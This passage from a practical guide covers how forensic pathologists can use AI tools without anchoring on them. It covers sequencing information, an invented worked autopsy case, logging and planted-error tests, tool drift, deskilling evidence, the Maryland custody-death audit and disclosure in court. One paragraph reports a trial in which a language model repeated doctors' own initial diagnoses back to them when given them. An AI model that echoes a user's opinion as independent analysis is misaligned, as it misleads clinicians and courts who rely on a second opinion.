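| 6. Resolve any disagreement | Splitting the difference, or giving in to the more confident side | A colleague's time and some delay | Forensic studies of second readers |
| 7. Sign | Approving a conclusion that nobody has examined | Time to read and rewrite | Argument rather than experiment |

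### What the pathologist sees, and when

The pathologist starts by listing the possible causes of the man's death. If opioid toxicity is already on her list, she can see that the tool's reading of 78% leaves the question open.

The next decision is what the pathologist should know when she examines the body. Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E) is a method for controlling the order in which an examiner receives information. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) uses a mistaken fingerprint match to explain why the method is needed. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners wrongly attributed a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, with "100%" certainty. A database search had listed his print as similar, and the examiners studied it alongside the print from the scene without first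 analysing each alone. The colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

Under LSU-E, the examiner starts with the evidence itself. The office then orders everything else by how strongly it pushes towards one conclusion (biasing power), how far its meaning depends on who reads it (objectivity), and how central it is to the task (relevance). Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet that rates each item from 1 to 5 on all three. Low ratings are better, and an item with high ratings comes late or not at all. For the man in the armchair, it might look like this:

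| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the pathologist receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, organs and slides | 1 | 3 | 1 | First |
| Oxycodone at the scene | 4 | 1 | 1 | Before the autopsy, because it affects which specimens she takes |
| Brother's account of chest pain | 4 | 4 | 2 | After she has examined the heart, while the body is still in the mortuary |
| Coronary tool's reading | 4 | 2 | 2 | After she has written her own estimate |
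| Officer's "probable heart attack" | 4 | 4 | 5 | Not before she signs, though it stays on file |

The top and bottom rows use the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for crime scene evidence and for an explicit hint about the conclusion. The other ratings are illustrative.

The oxycodone example shows why a pathologist cannot apply the method mechanically. The information could bias her, so the method would put it late in the order, but she may need it sooner because she may have only one chance to take the right specimens. George Floyd died under police restraint in 2020, and bystanders filmed his death. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the videos before the autopsy. Dror, who helped to develop LSU-E, considers this an incorrect use of the method, because an examiner should also ask whether a video might guide the autopsy more than bias it. For most offices,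 a sensible rule would be to hold back other people's conclusions but not facts that affect what to examine.

Experts can apply the same criteria and still disagree about the order in which to review evidence. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would review the evidence in a fictional child abuse case. About a third would start with the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording and read the suspect's statement last. Nearly as many would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's emotions would sway them. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a research review, finds it unclear how investigators could apply LSU-E. An office should therefore fix the order in advance for each type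 of case. It also needs someone other than the pathologist to screen the file, which is difficult in a small office where she takes the police call herself.

### What the tool receives

The same ratings can determine what information the tool receives. They matter most for a language model that receives the whole file, because it may repeat the police account as if it were an independent second opinion.

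One solution is to run the model twice, first on the autopsy findings alone and then with the background information added. If "coronary disease" moves to the top of the list only in the second run, the pathologist knows that the background information put it there. Language models can give different answers to identical input, so the office would have to repeat each run a few times before attributing the change to the added text.

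The pathologist should also not give the tool her provisional opinion. If she types "probably coronary disease, what do you think?", the tool may repeat her opinion back to her. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written hospital cases and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Some saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. The others wrote their diagnoses first and entered them along with the case, though the model was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases per group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not. The researchers ran this comparison after the trial and on few cases, but the difference is very large.

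For fingerprint database searches, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a coworker run the search and shuffle the candidates before the examiner sees them. The examiner gets the rankings and scores only after her first analysis, and must document and justify any change of mind. An office could treat SongCi's ranked diagnoses the same way.

### Whether a first opinion helps

Writing down an opinion before seeing the tool's output is the most common recommendation for avoiding anchoring. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, calls it a "plausible strategy". He co-founded a company that sells AI software for pathology, but the description is fair. The experiments show that it changes how people use advice, but not that it always improves their answers.

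*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared showing participants the AI's advice on radiology images from the start with showing it only after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore protects against bad advice but also leads people to reject some good advice. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they already felt committed to their answer.

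In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored 75% on average before seeing the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The model alone averaged 87%, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. If a tool is less accurate than its users, seeing its analysis first could lower their scores. Even with this model, answers on diagnosis and next steps got worse in 8% of cases after doctors consulted it.

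Other research counts against late advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites work in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before a first hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. People can also anchor on their own first answer. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, and those who leaned towards guilty were more likely to convict at the end.

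In forensic pathology, the main reason to record an opinion before seeing the tool's output is to keep that opinion independent. If the pathologist does this, her agreement with the tool carries some information, and the office can measure how much the tool changes her opinions. When a well-tested tool measures better than she does, she should still record her own figure first, but then give the tool's more weight. Writing down what would change her mind might make her less attached to her first answer, though this is a guess.

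### Showing uncertainty and explanations

Confidence scores, which designers often display to prevent overreliance, may themselves influence people's judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a face as more similar if they were told that the software had found greater similarity, although the researchers had assigned this information at random. A score of 0.94 next to "infarction" could similarly change how a pathologist sees the slide.

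Changing the type of output an AI tool gives may have little effect on how much experts rely on it. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* reports 140 assessments of lung scans in which radiologists could revise their findings after seeing an AI's. Neither the type of output nor the introductory tutorial significantly affected how often they did so. With so few assessments, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

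A range in the units of the measurement is probably more useful than a score. Given the coronary tool's errors in testing, a reading of 78% means a hand tracing would plausibly give between 72% and 87%. The pathologist can see at once that the true value may be below the 75% threshold. No study cited here tests whether such ranges reduce overreliance, but she can use them to decide when a second measurement is worthwhile.

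Explanations have a worse record. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. According to the research that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) summarises, explanations lead people to follow advice more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. They can even produce more overreliance than a prediction alone. These experiments suggest that visible reasoning is no harder to accept passively, at least when users cannot easily check it. Casu argues the opposite and puts explainability first among his strategies.

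One plausible reason is that people see that there is an explanation, find it sensible enough and move on. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites Vasconcelos and colleagues for the view that an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify. By this standard, the coronary tool's outline of the lumen is a good explanation, because a pathologist can see in seconds whether it follows the wall. A coloured patch over a region of heart muscle shows her where the program found something but gives her nothing to measure.

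Training alone is not enough to prevent overreliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors trained in AI literacy still showed automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis.

### Comparing and settling a disagreement

Cognitive forcing has a better record. It makes people think before they can accept an output, for instance by asking for a reason. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups it with other methods that get users to weigh the evidence themselves. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but demands more effort, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* adds that it makes systems less pleasant to use. A pathologist who meets the same prompt on 40 slides a day will soon type "agree" without thinking. It is better to save prompts for outputs that could change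 the conclusion, and to ask something specific, such as "Which part of the wall did the tool fill in?"

When the pathologist disagrees with the tool's output, she first checks that the tool received the right slide and that the case falls within its approved use. She then re-examines the original material and looks for a measurement or test that does not depend on her opinion or the tool's output. If the question is important and still unresolved, a second reader examines the material without knowing either. If the disagreement remains, she records it in the report.

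The second reader must not know the first reader's conclusion. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies in which examiners who knew a colleague's conclusion tended to agree with it, so their agreement was not independent support. Montana and colleagues suggest independent review for outputs that greatly affect the case or conflict with other findings. Since people who have committed to an answer seem less inclined to consult a colleague, the office should make this review automatic above a set level of disagreement. The review takes a second pathologist's time, and many offices have no second pathologist, but someone elsewhere can do it using digital slides.

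A second reader can also be wrong. In one study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. A single disagreement is therefore a reason to look again, but it does not show that the first reader was wrong.

### When a signature counts as oversight

Osborne argued in May 2026 that a human signature at the end does not amount to oversight. A scientist may approve an output without fully understanding it, and a polished summary may influence the reviewer meant to check it. She says people need capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool.

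In the case of the man in the armchair, capability means that the pathologist can recognise a wrongly drawn artery wall. She also needs the authority to reject the tool's reading and enough time to trace the artery herself. Her training should have included cases in which this tool failed. The information she needs is the original slide, the tool's map and the tool's known error. If she lacks any of these, she can still sign, but she may be unable to find the mistake.

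Pathologists can easily lose the time they need to check a tool's output. If the tool saves ten minutes per case and the office uses that time to schedule more autopsies, the pathologist has no time left for checking, although the written procedure still requires it.

Osborne also worries that a tool which is usually right teaches people to stop looking. She bases this on experience and general research on human factors rather than a trial of the five conditions. Still, her argument suggests that an office can test for the problem by asking the pathologist how the tool's output influenced her opinion. If the pathologist can't say, the office has little reason to count her signature as a check.

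### The man in the armchair

The notes for this invented case could read as follows:

| Step | Entry in the case notes |
|---|---|
| 1. Question, 3 March, 08:40 | Why did he die? Alternatives: coronary disease; opioid toxicity, with or without alcohol; bleeding in the brain; clot in the lungs. Told before autopsy: age, position of body, oxycodone at scene. |
| 2. Original material, 3 and 10 March | Heart 480 g, enlarged. One coronary artery narrowed, no clot in it. Lungs heavy and wet. No bleeding in the brain, no clot in the lungs. Blood, urine and stomach contents sent to the laboratory. Told after examining the heart: brother reports chest pain. Heart muscle slides: no infarction seen. |
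| 3. Provisional opinion, 10 March, 14:05 | Artery section B3, by eye: about 60% narrowed, fairly sure. Cause undetermined until toxicology arrives. A high opioid level would point to toxicity; a negative result would make coronary disease more likely. |
| 4. Output, 10 March, 14:12 | Coronary tool, section B3: 78%, plausible range 72% to 87%. No part of the wall filled in by rule. |
| 5. Comparison, 10 March, 14:20 | We differ by 18 points and fall on opposite sides of 75%. The tool's outline follows the wall. Hand tracing needed. |
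| 6. Resolution, 11 March | My tracing: 77%. Tracing by a colleague who had seen neither figure: 76%. I accept 77%; my estimate by eye was too low. Cause still undetermined. |
| 7. Signature, 2 April | Toxicology: high oxycodone level, and alcohol. Cause: combined toxicity of oxycodone and alcohol. Coronary disease recorded as a contributing condition. Narrowing changed from 60% to 77% after two tracings. |

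The tool was right about the artery, and the pathologist's figure was off by 17 percentage points, about the same error as that of the least accurate of the three senior pathologists in the tool's test. Averaging the two figures would have given 69%, on the wrong side of the threshold. The tracings settled the disagreement because they measured the same section directly. They could also have shown that the tool was wrong, for example if it had counted a loose clot as part of the wall.

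The corrected figure did not explain the death. The 75% threshold matters mainly when no other cause is found, and on 11 March nobody could yet rule out an overdose. The fluid in his lungs did not help decide between the explanations, because it can come from heart failure, intoxication, resuscitation or the process of dying, as Montana and colleagues point out. The normal heart muscle slides did not rule out a heart attack, because the earliest changes take hours to appear. Under the claim levels described earlier, the pathologist could report the tool's 78% only as a measurement.

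When the laboratory reported the oxycodone, the pathologist asked a toxicologist whether the level could have killed the man. Pharmacy records showed that he had filled his first prescription five days before his death, so he had little time to develop tolerance. If the toxicology result had been negative, the 77% would have been much stronger support for coronary disease. The manner of death remained a separate question, which depended on how many tablets he had taken and why.

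Steps 3 to 6 took perhaps half an hour of the pathologist's time and ten minutes of a colleague's. An office does not have time to do this for every slide, but most readings will not fall near a threshold or conflict with her estimate. The notes also create a record that a court may ask to see.

### Checking a drafted report line by line

When AI drafts the report, the pathologist's dictation takes the place of the provisional opinion, so the office has to keep the recording. She should check the draft while the body is still available and she remembers the examination. Reading the draft only to see whether it makes sense is a poor check because, as Osborne notes, people tend to find fluent text credible and complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this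 directly.

The pathologist needs separate passes to catch invented sentences and omissions. She finds invented sentences by tracing each sentence in the draft to its source, and omissions by checking that each finding in the recording appears in the draft.

| Check | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|
| Find each sentence's source in the recording, notes, photographs or laboratory file | "The hands and forearms show no injuries", which nobody dictated |
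| Play the recording and tick off each finding in the draft | A dictated bruise that the draft leaves out |
| Compare every number, unit, and "left" or "right" | A blood alcohol level of 0.30% instead of 0.03% |
| For every "no", "normal" and "intact", confirm that she examined the part | "The hyoid bone is intact" when she did not dissect the neck |
| Delete causal words that she did not use | "Fatal coronary disease" where she dictated "narrowed artery" |
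| Match the name and case number on every result | Another person's toxicology |
| Write the opinion section without the tool | A conclusion that repeats the police account |

If a sentence has no source, the pathologist deletes it or goes back to examine the body. She should not keep it just because it is probably true.

At ten seconds per sentence, the first pass, finding the source of each sentence, would take about 13 minutes for an 80-sentence report. The second pass takes as long as the recording. Together, they may use up most of the time the tool saved. A trained assistant could compare the draft with the recording, leaving the pathologist to check the medical meaning. The source links that Montana and colleagues propose would speed up the first pass.

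### Tools that cannot follow this order

Some tools have to produce their output before a pathologist has formed an opinion. The clearest case is a triage program that selects which bodies she examines, because she has no provisional opinion on a body she has never seen. She can form an opinion first only under the earlier rule for triage, which has her decide on each body before the program runs. A program that puts urgent cases at the top of the queue has a similar problem, because she knows why a case came first before she opens it.

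In virtual staining, the pathologist examines an image generated by the model, so even her first opinion depends on the model unless she works from the source image or a conventional stain.

A pathologist won't count 700 glomeruli by hand to get an answer independent of a counting tool, but she can count those in two or three randomly chosen areas before opening the tool's result for the same areas. With a program that marks fractures on a scan, she can record all her findings first if the software hides the marks until she has finished. An office should ask for this setting before it buys the program, because the supplier may have designed the marks to appear as soon as the scan opens.

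## Monitoring a tool and its users after adoption

A validation result can go out of date within a year if the supplier updates the software or the laboratory buys another scanner. Pathologists' habits can change too, and someone who at first traced every doubtful artery may accept the tool's readings unchecked within months. Osborne argues that forensic laboratories can build on existing practices such as audits, competency tests and corrective action, but must adapt them to model updates, drifting data and human review that becomes less meaningful over time.

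### What to log for each case

The entries below use the man in the armchair as an example.

| Log entry | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Coronary tool, version 2.3 | Which cases a faulty version affected |
| Input | Section B3, scanner 2, fresh body | Errors that cluster by scanner or decomposition; use on excluded cases |
| Output, or abstention | 78%, range 72% to 87% | A shift in the tool's readings over time |
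| First opinion, with time | 60%, 14:05 | How far the output moved the pathologist |
| Final opinion, with time | 77%, next day | Whether she accepted the output |
| Reason for an override or a change of mind | Two hand tracings agree with the tool | Recurring faults in the tool or in estimates by eye |
| Later evidence | Tracings of 77% and 76% | Who was right |

The software should automatically record the version and the times, and lock the pathologist's first opinion once she opens the output. Otherwise, she may enter both opinions at the end of the day, and the first will match the output more closely than an independent opinion would. For a drafting tool, the office keeps the recording, the unedited draft and the signed report. Comparing the draft with the signed report shows how many sentences she deleted, corrected or added.

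A pathologist who overrides the tool should be able to record that it received the wrong slide, that the case was outside its approved use, or that the output was wrong, and in what way. Recording only "disagree" is not useful. If pathologists mention a loose clot inside the outline of the wall in ten overrides in a month, the office has found a fault it can report to the supplier.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

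The simplest figure to take from the log is how often the final opinion matches the output. It can't separate a good tool from an inattentive user. If pathologists never reject a correct output, the figure is:

agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × e

Here *a* is the tool's accuracy and *e* is the erroneous acceptance rate. Very different offices can arrive at the same result:

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement rate | Wrong final answers per 100 cases |
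|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 95% | 0 |
| 90% | Half | 95% | 5 |
| 80% | Three quarters | 95% | 15 |

The override rate is 5% in all three offices, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. If the rate falls from 8% to 2% over a year, the supplier may have improved the tool, or staff may have stopped checking its output.

Casu suggests asking who overturned whom, and whether the human or the AI was right. Suppose a pathologist and the coronary tool judge whether 200 arteries are narrowed by 75% or more. Her first opinion differs from the output in 30 cases. She switches to the tool's answer in 24 of them and keeps her own in 6, which makes the agreement rate 97%. A colleague who has seen neither answer then traces all 30 arteries:

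| | Tool was right | Pathologist was right |
|---|---|---|
| She switched to the tool's answer | 16 | 8 |
| She kept her own answer | 2 | 4 |

The tool corrected 16 mistakes and caused 8, so she did better with it than without it. But she gave up a correct answer in 8 of the 12 cases where she had been right and the tool was wrong, which is a good reason to change how she uses it. The other 170 arteries may include some that she and the tool both got wrong, so the colleague should trace a random sample of those too.

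Anyone reporting such figures has to state the denominator. Casu, for example, mistakenly describes the 7% from the tumour cell experiment as a share of the cases in which pathologists were initially correct.

### Test cases with planted errors

An office learns of few errors from real cases, because most wrong outputs that a pathologist accepts look like correct ones in the log. It can directly measure how often pathologists accept wrong outputs by planting errors in test cases. This method comes from the experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions, and its value as a routine check in forensic offices is still unproven.

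Tests that plant errors in the tool's output must stay separate from live casework. If somebody alters an output in a real case and forgets to reverse it, the false reading could end up on a death certificate. A lawyer could also reasonably ask which other records contain deliberate errors. The office should use closed cases with well-established answers, give them new case numbers, and run them on a copy of the software that cannot write to the case management system.

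The planted errors should resemble those in the log and include omissions as well as wrong answers. For example, the tool might appear to have left a neck fracture unmarked on one scan and a dictated bruise out of one draft. Most outputs should be correct, since a test full of errors makes people unusually suspicious. Spreading the cases over the year gives a better picture than a single session when everybody is rested and alert. Afterwards, the pathologists can review the errors they missed. Casu recommends training on cases where the AI is demonstrably wrong. These cases would suit that purpose, but the office would then need new ones for the next test.

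Suppose four pathologists each see ten wrong outputs in a year and together accept 6 of the 40. The erroneous acceptance rate is 15% (95% interval about 7% to 29%). The office retrains them, and the following year they accept 3 of 40, or 7.5% (about 3% to 20%). The rate has halved, but chance could easily explain the drop. Estimates for individuals are even less precise. For a pathologist who accepted 2 of 10, the interval runs from 6% to 51%, so it would be unfair to discipline her on that basis.

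Small offices therefore need to pool their results. If ten offices of this size together accept 60 of 400 wrong outputs, the interval narrows to about 12% to 19%. Pooling requires the offices to use the same version of the tool, the same kinds of planted error and the same definition of acceptance. As in a reader study, one careless person can sway an office's result, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals show. For the same reason, adding pathologists helps more than giving the same four people more cases.

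### When the tool or its inputs change

To check an update, the office can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of, say, 100 stored images. If the program always gives the same answer to the same image, any difference comes from the software. As in the scanner tests before adoption, someone has to count how many readings cross the 75% threshold. The supplier's contract should let the office stay on the old version until it has finished this check. The supplier of an online chatbot may change the model without notice, so the office has to rerun its set on a schedule, testing each case several times.

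The supplier should not receive the fixed set of images. If the supplier used them to improve the tool, the tool would do well on them regardless of how it performed on other images.

Scanners can also change without being replaced. A technician can scan the same glass slide every Monday and log the reading. If the reading stays at 78% for months and then drops to 73% after a service visit, the scanner is the first thing to check. A slow decline over years may only mean that the slide's stain has faded.

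A shift in the mix of bodies is harder to notice, because neither the software nor the equipment has changed. The infarction program in the validation example flagged 14% of hearts. Among hearts without an infarction, it flagged 40% of the decomposed ones and 10% overall. If 10% of those hearts were decomposed, it must have flagged about 7% of the rest. If a hot summer raises the decomposed share to 30%, the program will flag about 20% of all hearts.

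In an office that examines 100 hearts a month, that means 20 flags instead of the usual 14. Chance alone can produce about 7 to 21 flags in a month, so 20 looks unremarkable. Over three months, the office would expect 42 flags, with a normal range of roughly 30 to 54, but it gets about 61. An office that logs decomposition can see the cause much sooner, because the share of decomposed bodies has tripled.

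The office should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning. The responses below are suggestions, since the right limits depend on the tool and on how much harm an error could do.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Software update | Run the fixed set before using the new version; revalidate every task whose outputs changed materially |
| New scanner or stain | Keep the tool off the new images until the office has compared the same slides on both |
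| More bodies of a kind the office tested too little | Exclude that group and test it |
| Flags or abstentions outside their normal range | Have a pathologist check a random sample of recent outputs within a week |
| Too many planted errors accepted | Retrain users or change the workflow; suspend the tool if the next test is no better |
| An error that could have changed a cause or manner of death | Suspend that use at once and look for other affected cases |
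| Supplier unable to say what changed, or a log without version numbers | Suspend until the office can tell which version produced which output |

One named person should have the authority to suspend the tool for the whole office without first proving that it has failed. The tool should stay suspended until someone has found the cause and it has passed the relevant tests again.

### Whether pathologists lose the skill

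An office can suspend a tool only if its pathologists can still do the work themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey study, defines deskilling as the decline of clinicians' existing skills because automation leaves them less independent practice. *Ontological deskilling* adds that trainees lose the repetition and correction through which skills develop.

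The best evidence on how AI affects doctors' unaided work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

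The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced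 doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no sign of a lasting gain.

This result does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. For the inexperienced group, that phase came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

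Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the risk is greatest when a tool fails for a day or gives no answer on a difficult case, because the pathologist must then rely on her own skill at short notice.

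The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study, so Casu overstates the evidence in writing that researchers have documented deskilling in radiology, colonoscopy and computational pathology. Applying the Polish result to forensic pathology requires a further inference. Colonoscopy is somewhat like looking for fractures on a scan, since both are visual searches, but it is unlike weighing the evidence on a cause of death.

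Regular unaided work is still sensible, because it takes little effort and an office would probably not notice a loss of skill from its own figures. The Polish team needed 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of six points. An office could withhold the tool from a random tenth of suitable cases. A colleague should check the results, because practice without correction can reinforce mistakes. Trainees should do a larger share of their cases unaided, because the Norwegian results suggest that using a tool does not by itself teach the skill.

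Offices can decide which tasks pathologists should practise by asking, as Osborne does, what humans must still be able to do well. Pathologists need to keep tracing arteries, recognising infarctions, reading scans and writing their own opinions, but few offices would suffer if their staff became slower at counting diatoms.

### Tracing the cases a defect affected

Suppose an update in May makes the coronary tool count loose clots as part of the artery wall, so some readings are too high. The office notices the error in September. Its log lists 900 readings from the faulty version, 70 of them 75% or higher. In 12 of those cases, the pathologist certified coronary disease as the cause of death.

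The office starts with the 12, continues with the other 58, and then checks a random sample of the remaining 830 in case the fault has effects nobody expected. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, up to 3% of the 830, or about 25 readings, could still be wrong. If the fault had made readings too low, the office would start with the cases in which someone stopped looking at the heart because of a low reading.

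When a tool is found to have a defect, a pathologist who had no part in an affected case traces the original image without seeing the tool's reading or the certified cause of death. Mixing in some unaffected cases keeps her from assuming that all the tool's readings are wrong. If her reading differs materially from the tool's, another pathologist reviews the whole case, because a new measurement does not always change the conclusion. Lawyers in open cases need to hear about the defect before this work is complete.

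All of this requires the office to keep the log, the slides and scans, and preferably a working copy of the old software. Searching old reports for mentions of the tool is a poor substitute for the log, since a pathologist may have used a reading without citing it.

### The Maryland audit as a model

The most useful precedent for a re-review concerned opinions reached without AI. After Maryland's former chief medical examiner, David Fowler, testified that George Floyd's death was not a homicide, more than 450 medical experts called for a review of deaths in custody during his tenure. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published the resulting audit, which covered 2003 to 2019.

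The designers started with a list of 1,313 deaths in custody and searched it for terms associated with restraint. They also checked public databases of deaths during police encounters, then read 139 complete files and selected 87 unexpected deaths during or soon after restraint. In 40 of the 87, the official cause of death did not mention restraint, asphyxia or police arrest, so searching only the cause-of-death statements would have missed almost half.

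The second source seems to have mattered. The Appeal's *How Deep is the Scandal at Maryland’s Medical Examiner Office?*, an investigation published before the results, noted that George King's death was missing from the state's list. The results later listed his death among those the reviewers judged to be homicides.

Next, the team removed the dead person's race, all names, and the original conclusions from the files, but kept the factual observations. Twelve forensic pathologists with no ties to the office reviewed the cases. Three of them examined each case separately, at least one from the United States and one from abroad. They gave a first opinion before seeing autopsy photographs that showed skin colour, and could then revise it. They changed the manner of death in only 9 of 255 reviews. If the three disagreed, they met to discuss the case but did not have to agree. They saw the original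 ruling only afterwards, and then said whether it was reasonable.

The reviewers agreed on homicide in 48 cases. The medical examiner's office had certified 12 of these as homicides and the other 36 as undetermined (29), accident (5) or natural (2). The reviewers differed from the office in 27 of the 32 deaths of Black people and 9 of the 16 deaths of White people. The audit report warns that this racial difference has several possible explanations. Across all cases in which the reviewers agreed with one another, the racial difference in how often they contradicted the office was not statistically significant.

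The idea of "excited" or "agitated" delirium, a supposed state of fatal agitation that medical bodies have since rejected, had affected many of the rulings. It appeared in the official cause of death in 42 cases. The office ruled one of these deaths a homicide, while the reviewers classified 25 as homicides. When a whole office shares a mistaken concept, it can spread through the office's cases much as a software fault would, and looking at cases one by one may never reveal it.

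The Maryland audit's three reviewers independently gave the same manner of death in only 38 of the 87 cases. They did so in 21 of the 36 disputed homicides and agreed on the other 15 after a meeting, where one persuasive colleague may have swayed the rest. An office that copies the method should report agreement before and after the meeting, as the audit did. It should also add comparison cases. The audit included no restraint deaths from other states, so it can't show whether reviewers would disagree with other offices as often as they did with Maryland's.

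Masking was also limited, because hiding whether police had applied the restraint would have hidden medically relevant facts. The Appeal objected that the reviewers would rely on the same information as the original examiners, and the reviewers often found too little detail about how long the restraint had lasted. Reviewers can correct an earlier judgment, but they can't supply evidence that nobody collected. Some key research on the dangers of face-down restraint appeared after 2019, which is a good reason to ask separately whether a ruling was wrong and whether it was reasonable at the time.

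It was difficult to make the review independent. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reports that so many US experts declined to take part that five of the twelve places went to pathologists abroad. The Attorney General's office also represents state agencies involved in some of the cases. For the legal review that followed, it separated the lawyers who represent those agencies from the lawyers reviewing the deaths. In an AI re-review, the supplier and the person who approved the tool have a similar conflict of interest.

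The 41 deaths under legal review are the 36 disputed homicides and five others in which two of the three reviewers favoured homicide. In its *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025), the Attorney General's office blames delays on incomplete files, a lack of dedicated funding and the age of the cases. In *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026), it promises each family a letter with the preliminary result, 30 days to submit information, and notice of the final decision before it becomes public.

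By July 2026, more than a year after the audit, the medical examiner's office had not changed the cause or manner of death on any of the 41 certificates. Before starting a re-review, an office should settle who can amend a certificate, how soon they must decide, and who will explain the decision to the family if the certificate stays the same.

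## Disclosing and defending AI-assisted opinions in court

A pathologist may have to defend an opinion years after signing it, when the supplier has replaced the software or gone out of business. She then depends on what she wrote down at the time. Courts have given experts little guidance so far. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's overview from October, reports that only a handful of courts have ruled on which of an expert's AI prompts and related work can enter the record. There seems to be no reported decision on a forensic pathologist's use of an AI tool, although many trial rulings go unpublished. Anyone preparing for court has to reason from general rules and cases about other experts.

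### What belongs in the report

A pathologist should disclose a tool if it could have changed a finding, the wording of a finding, or her choice of what to examine. This standard excludes spell-checkers but covers the coronary tool and drafting software. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites an evaluation in which 19 of 356 AI-written clinical notes (5.3%) contained errors that risked harm.

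The report should name the tool and its version, what data the tool received, and what it returned, including the range. It should also describe any disagreement, how the pathologist settled it, and whether her opinion would be different without the tool. If she ran two programs and only one agreed with her, the report should include both results.

For the man in the armchair, an unsound version might read:

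> AI analysis confirmed severe coronary artery disease (78% stenosis), consistent with sudden cardiac death.

A sound version is longer:

> I estimated by eye that the coronary artery on section B3 was about 60% narrowed. The coronary tool, version 2.3, then gave 78%, with a plausible range of 72% to 87%. Because the figures differed, I traced the artery by hand and obtained 77%. A colleague who had seen neither figure obtained 76%. I accept 77%. This figure describes one section and does not establish why he died. In my opinion, he died of the combined toxicity of oxycodone and alcohol. I would have reached the same opinion on the cause without the tool.

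In the first version, "confirmed" suggests that the pathologist and the tool reached the same figure separately, when their figures were 18 points apart. "Consistent with" is true but gives the court very little information, because a 78% narrowing is also consistent with an overdose. A reader could easily mistake the sentence for a statement of the cause of death.

If a pathologist used drafting software, two sentences are enough to disclose it, provided they are true: "Software drafted the description of findings from my dictation. I checked each sentence against the recording and wrote the opinion myself."

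With a language model, the exact prompt matters too. "Is this consistent with a fall?" may produce a different answer than "What could have caused these injuries?" In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case from 2024, a financial expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The judge ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can examine its reliability.

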